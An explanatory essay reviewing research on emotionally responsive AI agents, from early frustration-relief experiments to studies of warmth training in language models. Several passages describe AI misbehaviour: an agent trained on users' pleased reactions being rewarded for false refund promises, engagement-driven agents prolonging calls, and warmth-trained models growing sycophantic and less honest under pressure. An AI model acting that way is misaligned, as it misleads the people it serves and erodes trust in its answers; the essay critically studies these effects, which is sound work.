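Suppose a frustrated caller who is offered help stays for another nine minutes while the agent sorts out the payment, but gives up after two if the agent says nothing. A calm caller needs four more minutes with help and five without. If the caller is 50% likely to be frustrated, the call lasts an average of 6.5 more minutes with an offer of help and 3.5 without. If the company wants short calls, the agent should stay silent. It should offer help only when the probability of frustration is below 12.5%, so help goes to the callers who seem to need it least.

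Now suppose the company earns money from every minute, as a product paid for by engagement might. The signs reverse, and at a probability of 50% the agent offers help, just as the agent meant to serve the caller did. Someone listening to these calls could not tell the two agents apart, because their choices between help and silence differ only when the probability is between 12.5% and 22%.

The emotion recognition is identical in all three cases, and making it more accurate would make the agent better at whichever goal the company had chosen. Auditors of an affective agent therefore need to check its utilities as well as its error rate. This is easy when the utilities are listed in a table, but most current systems don't have one.

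### Policies learned from reactions

A developer can score a system's responses by how users react instead of assigning scores by hand. The system measures people's reactions to its responses, and training makes those that drew better reactions more likely.

According to *Introducing Hume's Empathic Voice Interface (EVI) API*, Hume AI trained EVI on human reactions, optimising for positive expressions such as happiness and satisfaction. With this approach, designers don't have to anticipate every situation, and the system can learn responses they would not have thought to specify.

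It also makes an expression of happiness the goal, and expressions are an unreliable guide to what people feel, and even more so to whether they got what they came for. If the agent says that a refund is on its way, the caller will probably sound pleased whether or not anyone has issued the refund. Training on that reaction alone would reward a false promise as much as a true one. A developer could reduce the problem by adding a second measure, such as whether the money arrived, but that takes days to observe, while tone of voice is available at once.

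Hume AI has argued that emotional intelligence has to come from training and can't be replicated with prompts. Its reasoning is partly commercial. Any developer can write a prompt, so prompts give nobody an advantage, whereas good data on human reactions is scarce. That may be true, but it only gives companies a reason to buy such data, which Hume's business depends on them doing. It doesn't show that users are better off. The company has since withdrawn EVI, the product that made the approach best known, with access ending on 13 November 2026.

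### Prompts and built-in adaptation

Many voice agents now rely on a prompt instead of a separate policy. The developer describes the desired manner, and the model decides how to apply it as it produces each reply. OpenAI's starter template for GPT-Live specifies a calm, friendly assistant that speaks warmly at an unhurried pace. If the user is frustrated, the assistant should "acknowledge it briefly and focus on the next helpful step".

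This instruction looks like a hand-written rule, but it gives the developer less to check. Software can log and count transfers because they are separate actions, whereas a brief acknowledgement is part of a reply and has no emotion label behind it to check. The instruction also does not specify which signals count. OpenAI's launch announcement describes how GPT-Live handles pauses and interruptions but does not claim that it detects emotion from tone, so a caller who sounds angry but stays polite may or may not trigger the rule.

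OpenAI also adds a layer that developers' prompts do not control. In ChatGPT, software checks the conversation as it unfolds and can steer a reply or end the call in higher-risk cases, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026).

Google's *Advanced audio dialog and generation with Gemini 2.5* justifies the affective dialogue setting on the grounds that the same words spoken differently can lead to very different conversations. Its *Live API capabilities guide* adds only that the model adapts its "response style". Neither document specifies which emotions the model distinguishes or whether it mirrors them, so developers who use the setting have to find out by experiment.

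It is also hard to tell which models do this. *Build real-time voice applications with Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.5 Transcribe* (Fortin and Schaeff, 2026) introduced a newer voice model, Gemini 3.8 Live, to developers in September 2026. Google Cloud tells developers that the affective setting is required only for the 2.5 model and does not apply to 3.8 Live. On the same page, Google states that 3.8 Live includes a related feature, which lets the model stay silent when a remark is not meant for it, but does not state this about affective dialogue. The newer model may adapt to tone by default, or Google may have dropped the feature. A company that moved its support line from one model to the other could change how the agent treats angry callers without anyone deciding to.

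### Fine-tuning for empathy

A prompt can also lose its effect as a conversation goes on. *From Measurement to Expertise* (Shayegani, Suh and colleagues, 2025) compares prompts with fine-tuning as ways to give a chatbot the right amount of empathy for the job.

In one study of 672 conversations between people and AI assistants, covering eight kinds of task, participants rated how much empathy they wanted before each conversation and how much they had perceived afterwards. They wanted far more empathy when dealing with a distressing situation than when learning a skill. The correlation between perceived empathy and satisfaction was 0.64.

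The team grouped the tasks into four clusters, and two of its members wrote a target pattern of empathy for each. GPT-4o then rewrote the assistant's side of real and synthetic conversations to fit these patterns. The team used the results to train four adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a language model to change its behaviour without altering its original weights. A developer can therefore keep one model and swap the adapter to suit the task.

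An unmodified Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters scored 0.27 out of 1 for fit with the target pattern in distressing, social and personal situations. A prompt describing the pattern raised the score to 0.66, and the adapter raised it to 0.87. The prompt's influence also faded over ten turns, while the adapter's stayed nearly constant. Shayegani and colleagues attribute the fading partly to the length of their prompts, which the growing conversation diluted. Both models in the study were small, and current ones follow long instructions much better, so the adapter's advantage over prompting may have shrunk.

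Across all the tasks, the adapters narrowed the average gap between desired and perceived empathy by about 73%. However, the original assistants were rated by people who had talked to them, while the adapters were scored by a model that the team had trained on those people's ratings. The model's scores had a correlation of only 0.43 with the real ones. The result shows that fine-tuning can reliably produce a chosen style, but it is much weaker evidence that users would feel better understood.

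In one of the paper's examples, a person with cancer asks, some way into a conversation, how a class of immunotherapy drugs works. The unmodified model explains the drugs and recommends talking to a doctor. The adapted model also explains them, but surrounds the explanation with praise for the person's strength and assurances that they are not alone. Some patients would be grateful for that, but others would find it tiresome after a few answers.

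The adapters also respond to the task rather than the person. Someone calmly planning a difficult conversation with a relative gets the same adapter as someone in tears about it, so the system is not yet an affective agent in the full sense. Shayegani and colleagues suggest blending several adapters as a conversation shifts, but they trained and tested each one separately. On the support line, an adapter for billing questions would presumably be brisk even when the caller was shouting. To adapt to the caller, the system would again need an estimate of what they feel and a policy for acting on it.

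## Does adapting to emotion help the user?

Suppose a company gives its support line an agent that apologises whenever it judges a caller to be frustrated, and callers' average satisfaction rises from 3.0 to 4.0 out of 5. Satisfaction may have risen because the agent could tell which callers were upset, or because most people like an apology. To find out, the company would need a sham-adaptation control, a version that apologises just as often but at moments unrelated to the caller's mood. If that version scored 3.9, emotion recognition would account for only a tenth of the gain, and the company could drop it and keep the apologies.

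The experiments used to argue for affective agents rarely include such a control. Most compare a responsive agent with an unresponsive one, so they can't separate the effect of detecting emotion from the effect of behaving warmly.

### Sympathy from the machine that caused the trouble

Klein, Moon and Picard (1999), in *This Computer Responds to User Frustration*, tested their agent on 70 people who thought they were trying out a web game for a chance to win $100. For about half of them, the character on screen kept freezing while the clock ran on. After five minutes, each player answered one of three questionnaires on the computer. The first did not ask about feelings. The second asked about delays and feelings but did nothing with the answers, so players could only vent. The third asked how frustrated the player was, paraphrased the answer, let the player correct it, and offered sympathy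 in proportion to the frustration. The most frustrated players read, "This computer apologizes to you for its part in giving you a crummy experience."

Everyone then played the same game without freezes. The researchers had made it dull on purpose, and players could stop after three minutes. Among players whose first game had frozen, those who had received sympathy played for about 16 minutes on average, compared with just under 12 for those whose feelings the computer had ignored and 9 for those who had vented. Klein and colleagues concluded that the agent had relieved some of the frustration the computer had caused.

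Players told the agent how they felt, so it did not detect their emotions itself. No group received sympathy that disregarded their answers, so the experiment can't show whether tailoring the reply mattered. The benefit of sympathy did not differ significantly between players whose game had frozen and players whose game had run smoothly. This is weak evidence that tailoring didn't matter, since one would expect the same result if people just like a sympathetic computer. However, nearly all the players reported some frustration with the game, so the agent had frustration to relieve even when the game ran smoothly.

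The benefit to the players is also debatable. Their ratings of frustration and satisfaction showed no reliable difference between the questionnaires. The evidence for relief is that people spent longer on a boring game, which would also benefit a company that earns money from playing time. The longer journal version by Klein, Moon and Picard, also called *This Computer Responds to User Frustration*, discusses possible misuse as well as benefits.

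Three follow-up studies, with 42 participants in total, again found that this kind of response can reduce frustration. They also suggested that a character with a face and body works better than text alone, and that female characters may work better than male ones. With so few participants, the evidence for both suggestions is weak, and they need a larger test.

A fixed message can have an effect too. In an experiment described in *Interface agents to alleviate online frustration* (Baylor and Rosenberg-Kima, 2006), an error message stopped students from answering a survey. An animated character called Survey Sam then apologised, expressed empathy or said nothing. After either message, students tended to blame the program for their frustration instead of themselves. The benefit was modest but real, and it required no estimate of what any particular student felt, because the designers had planted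 the error message and knew it was annoying.

An agent that did try to detect its users' emotions was less successful. *The effectiveness of social agents in reducing user frustration* (2006) tested one that reacted to people's facial expressions while they browsed a shopping website. Highly frustrated users reported that it often made them more frustrated. Facial expressions are an unreliable sign of what someone feels, so some of the agent's reactions were probably misplaced. But even a well-timed reaction may irritate someone who just wants the website to work.

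### A hidden person in place of the software

Software in the early 2000s could not recognise emotion well enough for a fair test of what good recognition might achieve. Lesley Axelrod and Kate Hone, at Brunel University, therefore ran a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person does what participants believe the machine is doing. This method lets researchers test a design before anyone can build it. However, a person usually reads other people much better than software does, so a good result is closer to an upper limit on how well the software would work than a forecast.

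*Emotional Recognition in Computing* (Axelrod, 2009) describes an experiment in which 60 people played a word puzzle with seven answers to find. All of them could press a button for a clue. For half the players, a researcher behind a one-way mirror also sent a clue whenever the player's face, posture or noises suggested that they wanted one. The researcher judged this by instinct, without a written rule. Half the players in each group knew in advance that the system might respond to their emotional expressions.

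Players with the hidden helper found 6.97 of the seven answers on average, compared with 6.0 for the others. They also rated their mood afterwards as more positive, at 3.2 compared with 4.8 on a scale from 1 (very positive) to 9 (very negative). Both differences were statistically significant, and Axelrod took them as evidence that recognising emotion improves performance and satisfaction.

Yet the helped players also received more clues. They pressed the button about as often as everyone else, twice on average, so the researcher's clues came on top of the ones they had asked for. Extra clues would help anyone with a word puzzle, whatever their mood. The experiment lacked a fair control, a group sent the same number of extra clues at random moments. The researcher could also see each player's screen, so could tell when someone was stuck without looking at their face. Only 13 of the 60 players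 believed that the computer had responded to their emotions.

A follow-on experiment tried to turn the researcher's instinct into explicit rules. The hidden helper responded only to particular expressions that had often prompted clues in the original study, and some players were trained to use those expressions. The results were inconclusive, leaving open whether the original gain depended on reading emotion at all.

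Bickmore and Schulman (2007), in *Practical Approaches to Comforting Users with Relational Agents*, also used a hidden operator, but they asked whether an agent needs to recognise emotion at all. Sixteen people did mental arithmetic under time pressure, with an annoying sound for each wrong answer. A life-sized animated character called Louise then asked how they felt. Each person tried two versions. In one, they picked an answer such as "stressed" or "disappointed" from a short list, and Louise gave a suitable reply with a concerned or happy face. In the other, they could talk freely, but she always gave the same neutral reply, that what they had said was interesting.

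Positive mood fell less when Louise gave the suitable reply, and people were slightly more satisfied with her (3.2 out of 7, compared with 2.6). The paper reports both differences as significant and no reliable difference on the other six measures. The satisfaction result is weaker than reported, because its test statistic gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.057, just above the usual limit of 0.05.

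Bickmore and Schulman's experiment is too weak to support their conclusion that sophisticated emotion recognition is unnecessary and can even be counter-productive, since neither version of their agent used it. The reply that ignored people's feelings was also bland, so the experiment can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of warmth. A warm reply that was wrong about the person's mood would have made a better comparison. The experiment does give some support to a much simpler method, asking people how they feel. Language models have mostly removed the choice it posed between letting people talk freely and giving them a relevant answer, because they can do both.

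### When the response has to fit the person

An experiment with a talking car comes much closer to separating the two effects. In *Matching In-Car Voice with Driver State*, Jonsson, Nass and colleagues (2005) showed 40 drivers about five minutes of film clips, happy ones for half the drivers and sad or disturbing ones for the rest. They then drove through a video game with a steering wheel and pedals, while a recorded passenger made the same 36 remarks to everyone, about such things as the speed limit and a lighthouse. Half the drivers in each mood group heard an energetic, happy voice, and half heard a subdued, sad one.

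Drivers who heard a voice that matched their mood had fewer than half as many accidents as those who heard a mismatched voice. They also talked to the voice more and felt more alert. Both voices were used with drivers in each mood, and neither reduced accidents regardless of mood. The benefit therefore came from matching the voice to the driver's mood, which is what an affective agent is supposed to do.

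The evidence is thin, though. Each combination of mood and voice had only ten drivers, and the p-value for accidents is almost exactly 0.05. Drivers whose car voice matched their mood did not respond significantly faster to a horn. *Improving automotive safety by pairing driver emotion and car voice emotion* (2005) describes the same experiment, so it does not count as a replication. The experiment also had no drivers without a voice. The matched voice may have helped people drive safely, or the mismatched voice may have distracted them, in which case a car with no voice would be safest.

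The car did not have to detect drivers' moods, because the researchers had created them. The experiment therefore estimates the benefit of adapting to a correctly identified mood. How much of that benefit remains in a real car depends on how often the software is wrong and how varied drivers' moods are.

To see why, take round numbers and suppose that drivers have 10 accidents with a mismatched voice and 5 with a matched one. If 80% of drivers are happy, a car that always uses the energetic voice will match most of them:

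- one energetic voice for everyone: (0.80 × 5) + (0.20 × 10) = 6 accidents on average
- a voice chosen by a detector that is right for 75% of drivers: (0.75 × 5) + (0.25 × 10) = 6.25 accidents

The detector makes things slightly worse, even though matching is valuable and the detector is usually right. It only helps if it is right more than 80% of the time, because the car could achieve 80% by assuming that everyone is happy. If moods were evenly split, any accuracy above 50% would help. Current systems often struggle to do better than always guessing the most common emotion. In the robot conversations that Dragut and colleagues studied, GPT-4 did only somewhat better than a program that always answered "happiness".

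### Tutors

A tutoring system can change the exercise as well as its tone, so it has more to gain from knowing how a student feels. *A Time for Emoting* (D'Mello, Lehman and colleagues, 2010) describes an unusually complete test, in which software both detected emotion and responded to it. The emotion-sensitive version of AutoTutor detected boredom, confusion and frustration from the conversation and the student's face and body movements, then used that estimate to choose its response. The study compared it with the original AutoTutor, a demanding baseline because it already adapted to what students understood.

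The emotion-sensitive version helped students who began with little knowledge of the subject, but not those who knew more. Averaging the results of all the students would have hidden this difference.

The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of detecting emotions. The new version both sensed emotions and responded to them in ways that the original did not, so a tutor that gave every beginner the same encouragement might have done equally well. The difference between beginners and others fits either explanation. Beginners are probably confused and frustrated more often, which gives a detector more to detect, but they are also likely to need more encouragement. A school could identify the students who stand to benefit by giving them a short test beforehand, which costs less than monitoring them with a camera.

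Kindness alone is also likely to produce only limited gains in learning. According to *I Feel Your Pain*, a review of teaching strategies that respond to emotion, feelings probably affect learning only indirectly, through their effect on thinking. An anxious student does worse because thoughts of failure take up working memory. A tutor can help by easing the anxiety or making the task less demanding. If a student's feelings aren't interfering with the work, sympathy probably won't improve learning.

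### Language models as listeners

Chatbots and voice agents can now produce fluent sympathy with almost no effort, which makes experiments on warm behaviour easy to run. In one, 394 people talked to a banking assistant, built on Hume AI's EVI, that was either empathic or not. When the interaction went wrong, as it did for some people, those with the empathic assistant were more satisfied and less verbally aggressive. This finding is useful for support lines, where things often go wrong. But the experiment had no version that was equally empathic while misreading the caller, so it can't show whether reading the caller correctly made a difference. Hume AI, which had an interest in the result, took part in the research.

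*From Dyads to Groups* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two supportive agents are better than one. Each of 150 people recalled a conflict with a friend or relative that had made them angry, and a worry about work, money or health. They discussed both troubles with either one agent or a pair of agents in a group chat. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, with instructions to be empathic and to ease negative feelings. Afterwards people rated whether they felt better and more able to cope.

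The pair scored 5.39 out of 7 and the single agent 4.83 (p = 0.006). People felt more connected to the pair, and this feeling statistically accounted for the difference in scores. They did not trust the pair significantly more.

That p-value makes the result look firmer than it is. The analysis treats 262 ratings from 140 people as if each came from a different person, although most people gave two. The paper's later experiments are a bigger reason for doubt, because the same arrangement of two agents scored 4.91 in the second and 4.82 in the third, about what the single agent had scored in the first. The experiments had different participants, so the comparison is loose, but the pair's score changed as much between experiments as the pair and the single agent had differed in the first.

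Adding more agents did not help. In the second experiment, groups of three scored 5.33 and groups of four 4.92, and the differences between group sizes were not significant. In the third experiment, pairs in which one agent gave sympathy and the other gave advice scored 5.01 or 4.90, depending on which spoke as Agent 1. Two sympathetic agents scored 4.59 and two advisers 4.30. Hu and colleagues count this as support for their prediction that the mix matters, but the overall p-value was 0.087, so the differences could easily be due to chance. If the pattern is real, people with a problem want advice as well as sympathy.

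None of these experiments tested emotion detection. Participants began by writing about what had upset them, and agents in every group could read the account, so there was little left to detect. Hu and colleagues also cite a 2023 meta-analysis in which conversational agents reduced symptoms of depression and stress. Symptom reduction is a more important outcome than a rating given minutes after a chat, but both can result from good advice, practice at coping or having something to talk to.

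User ratings alone can't show that detecting emotions helped, because people in the robot test felt fairly well understood by software that misread their emotions more than half the time.

### Have the contradictions gone away?

In *Affective interaction*, Beale and Creed (2009) reviewed the main early experiments on agents that simulate emotion, across several fields of use, and found both similarities and inconsistencies in the results. They warned that designers were giving agents emotional expressions without understanding how these would affect people. The review covered only emotions that agents display, so it does not show what recognising the user's emotions adds.

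Some of the disagreement probably arose because "emotional agent" covered different kinds of behaviour. *Computers that care* compared two of them in an experiment with 96 people. People liked and trusted an agent more, and felt more supported, when it expressed emotion about their situation, but not when it expressed emotion about its own. An experiment that mixed the two could find a large benefit or none, depending on the proportions.

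The choice of measure can also make results hard to interpret. In another experiment, 36 people told an animated listener about events they had witnessed, and the listener's facial expressions were sometimes appropriate to the story and sometimes not. People took longer when the expressions were inappropriate, the opposite of what earlier studies had found. A longer conversation may mean that the speaker is enjoying it, or that the listener's odd reactions are making the story harder to tell. Klein, Moon and Picard's playing times are ambiguous in the same way.

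Later work has strengthened the evidence that people like a system more when it behaves sympathetically, especially after something has gone wrong. It has not settled whether detecting emotion increases this effect. The table converts some of the published results into standard deviations so they can be compared. An effect of 0.8 means the average person in the better group did better than about 79% of people in the other group.

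| Study | How the system knew what the user felt | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues | The user reported it | Longer play, compared with ignoring feelings | 0.8 |
| Axelrod | A hidden person judged it | More puzzle answers found | 0.7 |
| Axelrod | A hidden person judged it | Better mood afterwards | 0.8 |
| Jonsson and colleagues | The researchers had induced it | Fewer accidents with a matched voice | 0.6 |
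| Bickmore and Schulman | The user chose it from a list | Greater satisfaction | 0.3 |
| Hu and colleagues | The user described the problem in writing | More perceived benefit from two agents than from one | 0.3 |

These effects are respectable, although small samples tend to exaggerate published effects. None of these experiments required software to infer a feeling from someone's face, voice or movements. Of the systems that did have to infer feelings this way, AutoTutor helped students who knew little, but the shopping agent often annoyed the customers who were already most frustrated. A company running a support line can reasonably expect callers to appreciate an apology when something goes wrong. It has much less reason to expect them to notice if the agent stopped analysing their voices and instead apologised whenever its log showed a third request for the account number.

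## Does an emotionally responsive agent deserve the trust it gains?

An apology can change what a caller believes as well as how they feel. Suppose the support-line agent apologises for the double payment and then promises a refund within five days. Many callers would believe that promise more readily than if the agent had been curt, although the apology is no evidence that the refund will arrive on time.

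### Why people respond socially to machines

In the 1990s, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass of Stanford University argued that people apply social rules to computers even though they know computers are not people. In one supporting experiment, people worked with a computer and then rated how well it had done. They rated it higher when they entered the ratings on that computer than on a different one, much as people soften their criticism of someone who is in the room. Reeves and Nass thought people respond this way automatically, without first reflecting, because for most of human history anything that talked was a person.

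In the *Computers that care* experiment, people trusted an agent more when it expressed emotion about their situation. But trust involves judging both whether somebody means well, which social psychologists call warmth, and whether they are good at the job, which they call competence. A kind friend may give terrible tax advice. In a language model, warmth is the degree to which its replies lead users to infer friendliness and good intent. Users can't judge from warmth whether the replies are correct.

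### The same words under a different label

Perceived empathy is how much a user feels understood and cared for, whatever happens inside the system. It depends heavily on who the user thinks is talking.

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) gave each recipient a message written by either an AI or a person and told them, truly or falsely, which it was. The AI's messages made people feel more heard, but believing that a message came from an AI made them feel less heard. Wakslak told the team's university that the two effects were similar in size and essentially cancelled out (USC, 2024). The human writers had no training in emotional support, so the result doesn't show that an AI matches a counsellor.

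*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants in which an AI wrote every reply and only the label, human or AI, changed. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. Those who suspected that their supposedly human correspondent had used AI also felt less empathy from the replies.

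The effect is moderate, and better models have not removed it. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) repeated the original study with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Participants described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds, and read a reply that supposedly came from an AI or another participant. The gap between the two conditions was 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original. The direction of the effect is clear, but the increase means little because this was a class project with 272 usable participants.

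The label mattered most when replies expressed shared feeling or care. In Zhao's data, it did not significantly affect whether people thought the writer understood them. This pattern seems reasonable, because "I'm so sorry" is evidence of care when it comes from a person, who has given up some time to write it and might do more later. A model would produce the same words for anybody. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) point out that people regard AI as unable to feel or to be invested in a relationship, and these qualities make support effective.

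Thinking less of identical facts because they carry an AI label is harder to justify. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports an experiment in which about 1,050 people rated medical advice under different author labels. They found advice labelled as an AI's less empathic and less reliable than advice labelled as a human's, by 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations respectively. Advice labelled as the joint work of a human and an AI was rated no better. An AI label is therefore a poor guide to accuracy, because it lowers trust in good and bad advice alike.

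*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) found that outside readers preferred the AI's replies even when they knew the source. But those readers were judging written replies and did not need comfort themselves. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports that people tend to choose a human when they can pick the source of the empathy they receive. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* calls this a paradox, but the findings are easier to reconcile if the ratings measure how well a reply is written and the choices reflect whether anybody cares.

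### Empathy without understanding

A system can also display empathy while doing little to understand the person. Cuadra, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Empathy?*, prompted chatbots to show empathy in conversations with or about people of 65 different identities. The chatbots expressed it easily, sometimes even encouraging people who identified with Nazism, but they did worse than humans at interpreting a person's experience and exploring it with questions. Newer models probably respond better to people who identify with Nazism, but they can still express empathy without finding out what is wrong, because an agent can say "I understand how frustrating this is" just as easily whether or not it has found the problem.

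Like the people who talked to Dragut's robot, users may not notice this gap, but some become uneasy when they learn that an empathic message came from an AI. Yin and colleagues' participants reported an "uncanny valley" response, a phrase that originally described the discomfort people feel at a robot or an animated face that is almost human. Nothing about the message itself looked wrong, so making it more convincing would not have helped. People with a more positive view of AI reacted less negatively, which suggests that the unease may fade as AI becomes familiar. Losing this unease would be welcome if the systems were reliable, but otherwise it would remove one of the few things that make users hesitate.

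### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable a system is. Users trust too much when they believe an agent that is often wrong, and too little when they ignore one that is usually right.

Suppose callers ask the support line 100 questions and can't tell right answers from wrong ones. A plain-spoken agent answers 85 correctly, and callers act on 70% of what it tells them. A warmer agent persuades them to act on 90%. The table shows what happens if warmth doesn't change accuracy, and if it reduces the number of correct answers from 85 to 78.

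| Agent | Right answers acted on | Wrong answers acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, 85% correct | 59.5 | 10.5 |
| Warm, 85% correct | 76.5 | 13.5 |
| Warm, 78% correct | 70.2 | 19.8 |

Even if the warm agent is as accurate as the plain one, callers who trust it more are harmed by more wrong answers, though they also benefit from many more right ones. With the loss of accuracy, they act on almost twice as many wrong answers as they did with the plain agent. They are still slightly better off with the less accurate warm agent if a wrong answer does only as much harm as a right one does good. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm, as it easily might with medicines, they are better off with the plain agent.

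### What training for warmth does to accuracy

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether warmth reduces accuracy. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 replies in 1,617 real conversations with people to sound warmer, instructing it to preserve their meaning and factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations.

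To check that the models had become warmer, the researchers measured whether the replies sounded more like a friend's than a stranger's. Human raters also found them warmer. Most of the change came in the first two passes through the training data, so the researchers compared each model at that point with its original version.

Both versions answered questions from four sets, covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The researchers turned the medical exam questions into ordinary requests for help, so that "a 15-year-old boy" became "my brother, a 15-year-old". They also added statements that expressed an emotion, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately", showed closeness or deference to the model, or explained how much was at stake. Each question appeared with and without a false belief from the user, such as "I think it's London" after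 a question about the capital of France.

The original models got between 4% and 35% of the unaltered questions wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increase was largest for medicine, at 8.6 points, and smallest for general knowledge, at 4.9. When users said they were sad, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness did not change the gap significantly, and admiration for the model narrowed it to 5.24 points.

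The warm models were also more sycophantic, agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. Their error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the original models' when the user stated a false belief.

These models were warm towards everybody, so most of the study concerns tone rather than adaptation to the user. The sadness result is more relevant to adaptation because it compares answers to the same questions when only the user's stated mood has changed. An affective agent should be gentler with a sad user but no less accurate.

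### From 7 points to "10 to 30"

The increase in errors of 10 to 30 points reported in the paper's abstract is for the worse combinations of model and question. The average increase across all five models on plain questions was 7.43 points.

The 2025 preprint of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher) gives results for each model. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each one lost through warmth training.

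| Model | Plain question | User is sad | User states a false belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70b | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32b | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Simple average | 6.8 | 11.3 | 8.6 | 14.7 |

The simple averages differ slightly from 7.43 and 11.9 because the published figures come from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the models and the question sets.

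The study covers 90 combinations of model and question type, and the loss exceeded 10 points in about a third of them. Nearly all of those involved Mistral-Small or Qwen-32b, and only Qwen-32b lost more than 20 points. GPT-4o, the one commercial model, lost between 2 and about 8. When the user was sad, the loss was larger for three models but smaller for GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. The warning about vulnerable users is therefore well supported for some models but not for all.

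The university's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), restates the range as "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", which is yet another quantity. When the user was sad and wrong, Qwen-32b's accuracy fell by 27.5 percentage points, from about 77% to 49%, which means it made more than twice as many mistakes.

### Is warmth to blame, or the training?

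Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever it is meant to teach, so the researchers looked for explanations other than warmth. Warm replies were shorter on average, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect from 7.43 points to 6.99. The warm models also scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge, school mathematics and refusal of harmful requests, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

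A company that ran only those tests would conclude that warmth had done no harm. It isn't clear why the tests didn't reveal the problem. One possible reason is that multiple-choice questions and sums leave little room for tact, but the researchers also ran the knowledge and mathematics tests with less randomness in the models' output, which may have contributed.

For the most important control, the team fine-tuned "cold" versions of Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be concise and unemotional. Across conditions, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than those of the original models to 13 points lower. If fine-tuning on these conversations had caused the rise in errors, the cold models should have shown a similar rise.

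In the preprint, however, cold training made Llama-70b about 7 points more accurate on plain questions, so the cold model is not a neutral baseline. Learning to be concise may have helped it, in which case comparing warm and cold models exaggerates the harm that warmth does. The preprint lacked the obvious control, a model trained on the original replies with their tone unchanged.

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, in neutral and warm versions. Neutral training often did as much damage as warm training. Both lowered Llama-8b's score on common misconceptions by 9 points, while a DeepSeek model's mathematics score fell by 27 points after neutral training and 23 after warm training. Shi and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, a mismatch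 between a model's training material and its later tasks. These models trained on long chats but were tested mostly on single questions.

This is a good reason to require a neutral control, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and models with only seven or eight billion parameters, and their training harmed abilities that Ibrahim and colleagues' training mostly preserved. They also tested misconceptions and medicine with multiple-choice questions, a format in which the earlier study found little loss. On general knowledge, where their models answered freely, warm training lowered the scores of two of the three models by 4 points more than neutral training did, close to the 4.9 points in the earlier study. The DeepSeek model, however, scored higher after warm training than after neutral training.

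Another of their experiments makes warmth look worse than the paper's title suggests. They built a smaller training set that matched the tasks in their tests, which avoided most of the general damage. One test, MASK, checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. Uniformly warm training lowered honesty on MASK in all three models, from 50% to 27% in Llama's case. All three were more honest than this when the training replies were warm only for emotional support, and direct, firm or professional for other tasks. Individual scores are noisy because there were only 125 questions, but the consistent direction suggests that training models to be warm in tasks that don't call for it does harm.

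Careless fine-tuning seems to damage models, and training them to be warm in every situation seems to do further damage, mainly when the truth is unwelcome. How much this further damage affects current products is unknown. Ibrahim and colleagues tested models from 2024, one reply at a time, and mostly used one method of making them warm. They note that commercial developers may have better training methods, and that users may rarely combine a personal disclosure with a factual question in one message.

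### Keeping the warmth without the errors

A developer could prompt a model to be warm instead of fine-tuning it. Ibrahim and colleagues tried this on three models and found smaller, less consistent losses in accuracy than with fine-tuning. In the preprint, a warm prompt made Llama-70b 4.4 points more accurate on plain questions, but almost 4 points less accurate when the user was both sad and wrong. Qwen-32b lost about 4 points on plain questions and 10 when the user was sad and wrong.

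The wording of the prompt matters too. Shi and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm at all times cut its general-knowledge score from 73% to 62%. Telling it to be warm about emotional content and direct about facts gave the best score of the eight prompts they tried. Even with the best prompt, though, GPT-4o-mini gave the sycophantic answer 89% of the time on a forced-choice test.

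An agreeable persona can make a model more sycophantic, but the effect varies by model. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compared agreeable and disagreeable personas in 13 open models. The agreeable persona made Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B much more sycophantic, while models such as GPT-OSS 20B were less susceptible. The paper recommends explicitly instructing models to put accuracy first, which is easy enough to be worth trying.

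Evidence from models' internal activity also suggests that warmth and false agreement can be separated. Researchers can "steer" a model by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity while it runs. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), steering changed how soon Qwen3-30B gave in to a mistaken user without changing how much it praised them. In principle, a developer could therefore make a model give in less to mistaken users while keeping its friendly tone.

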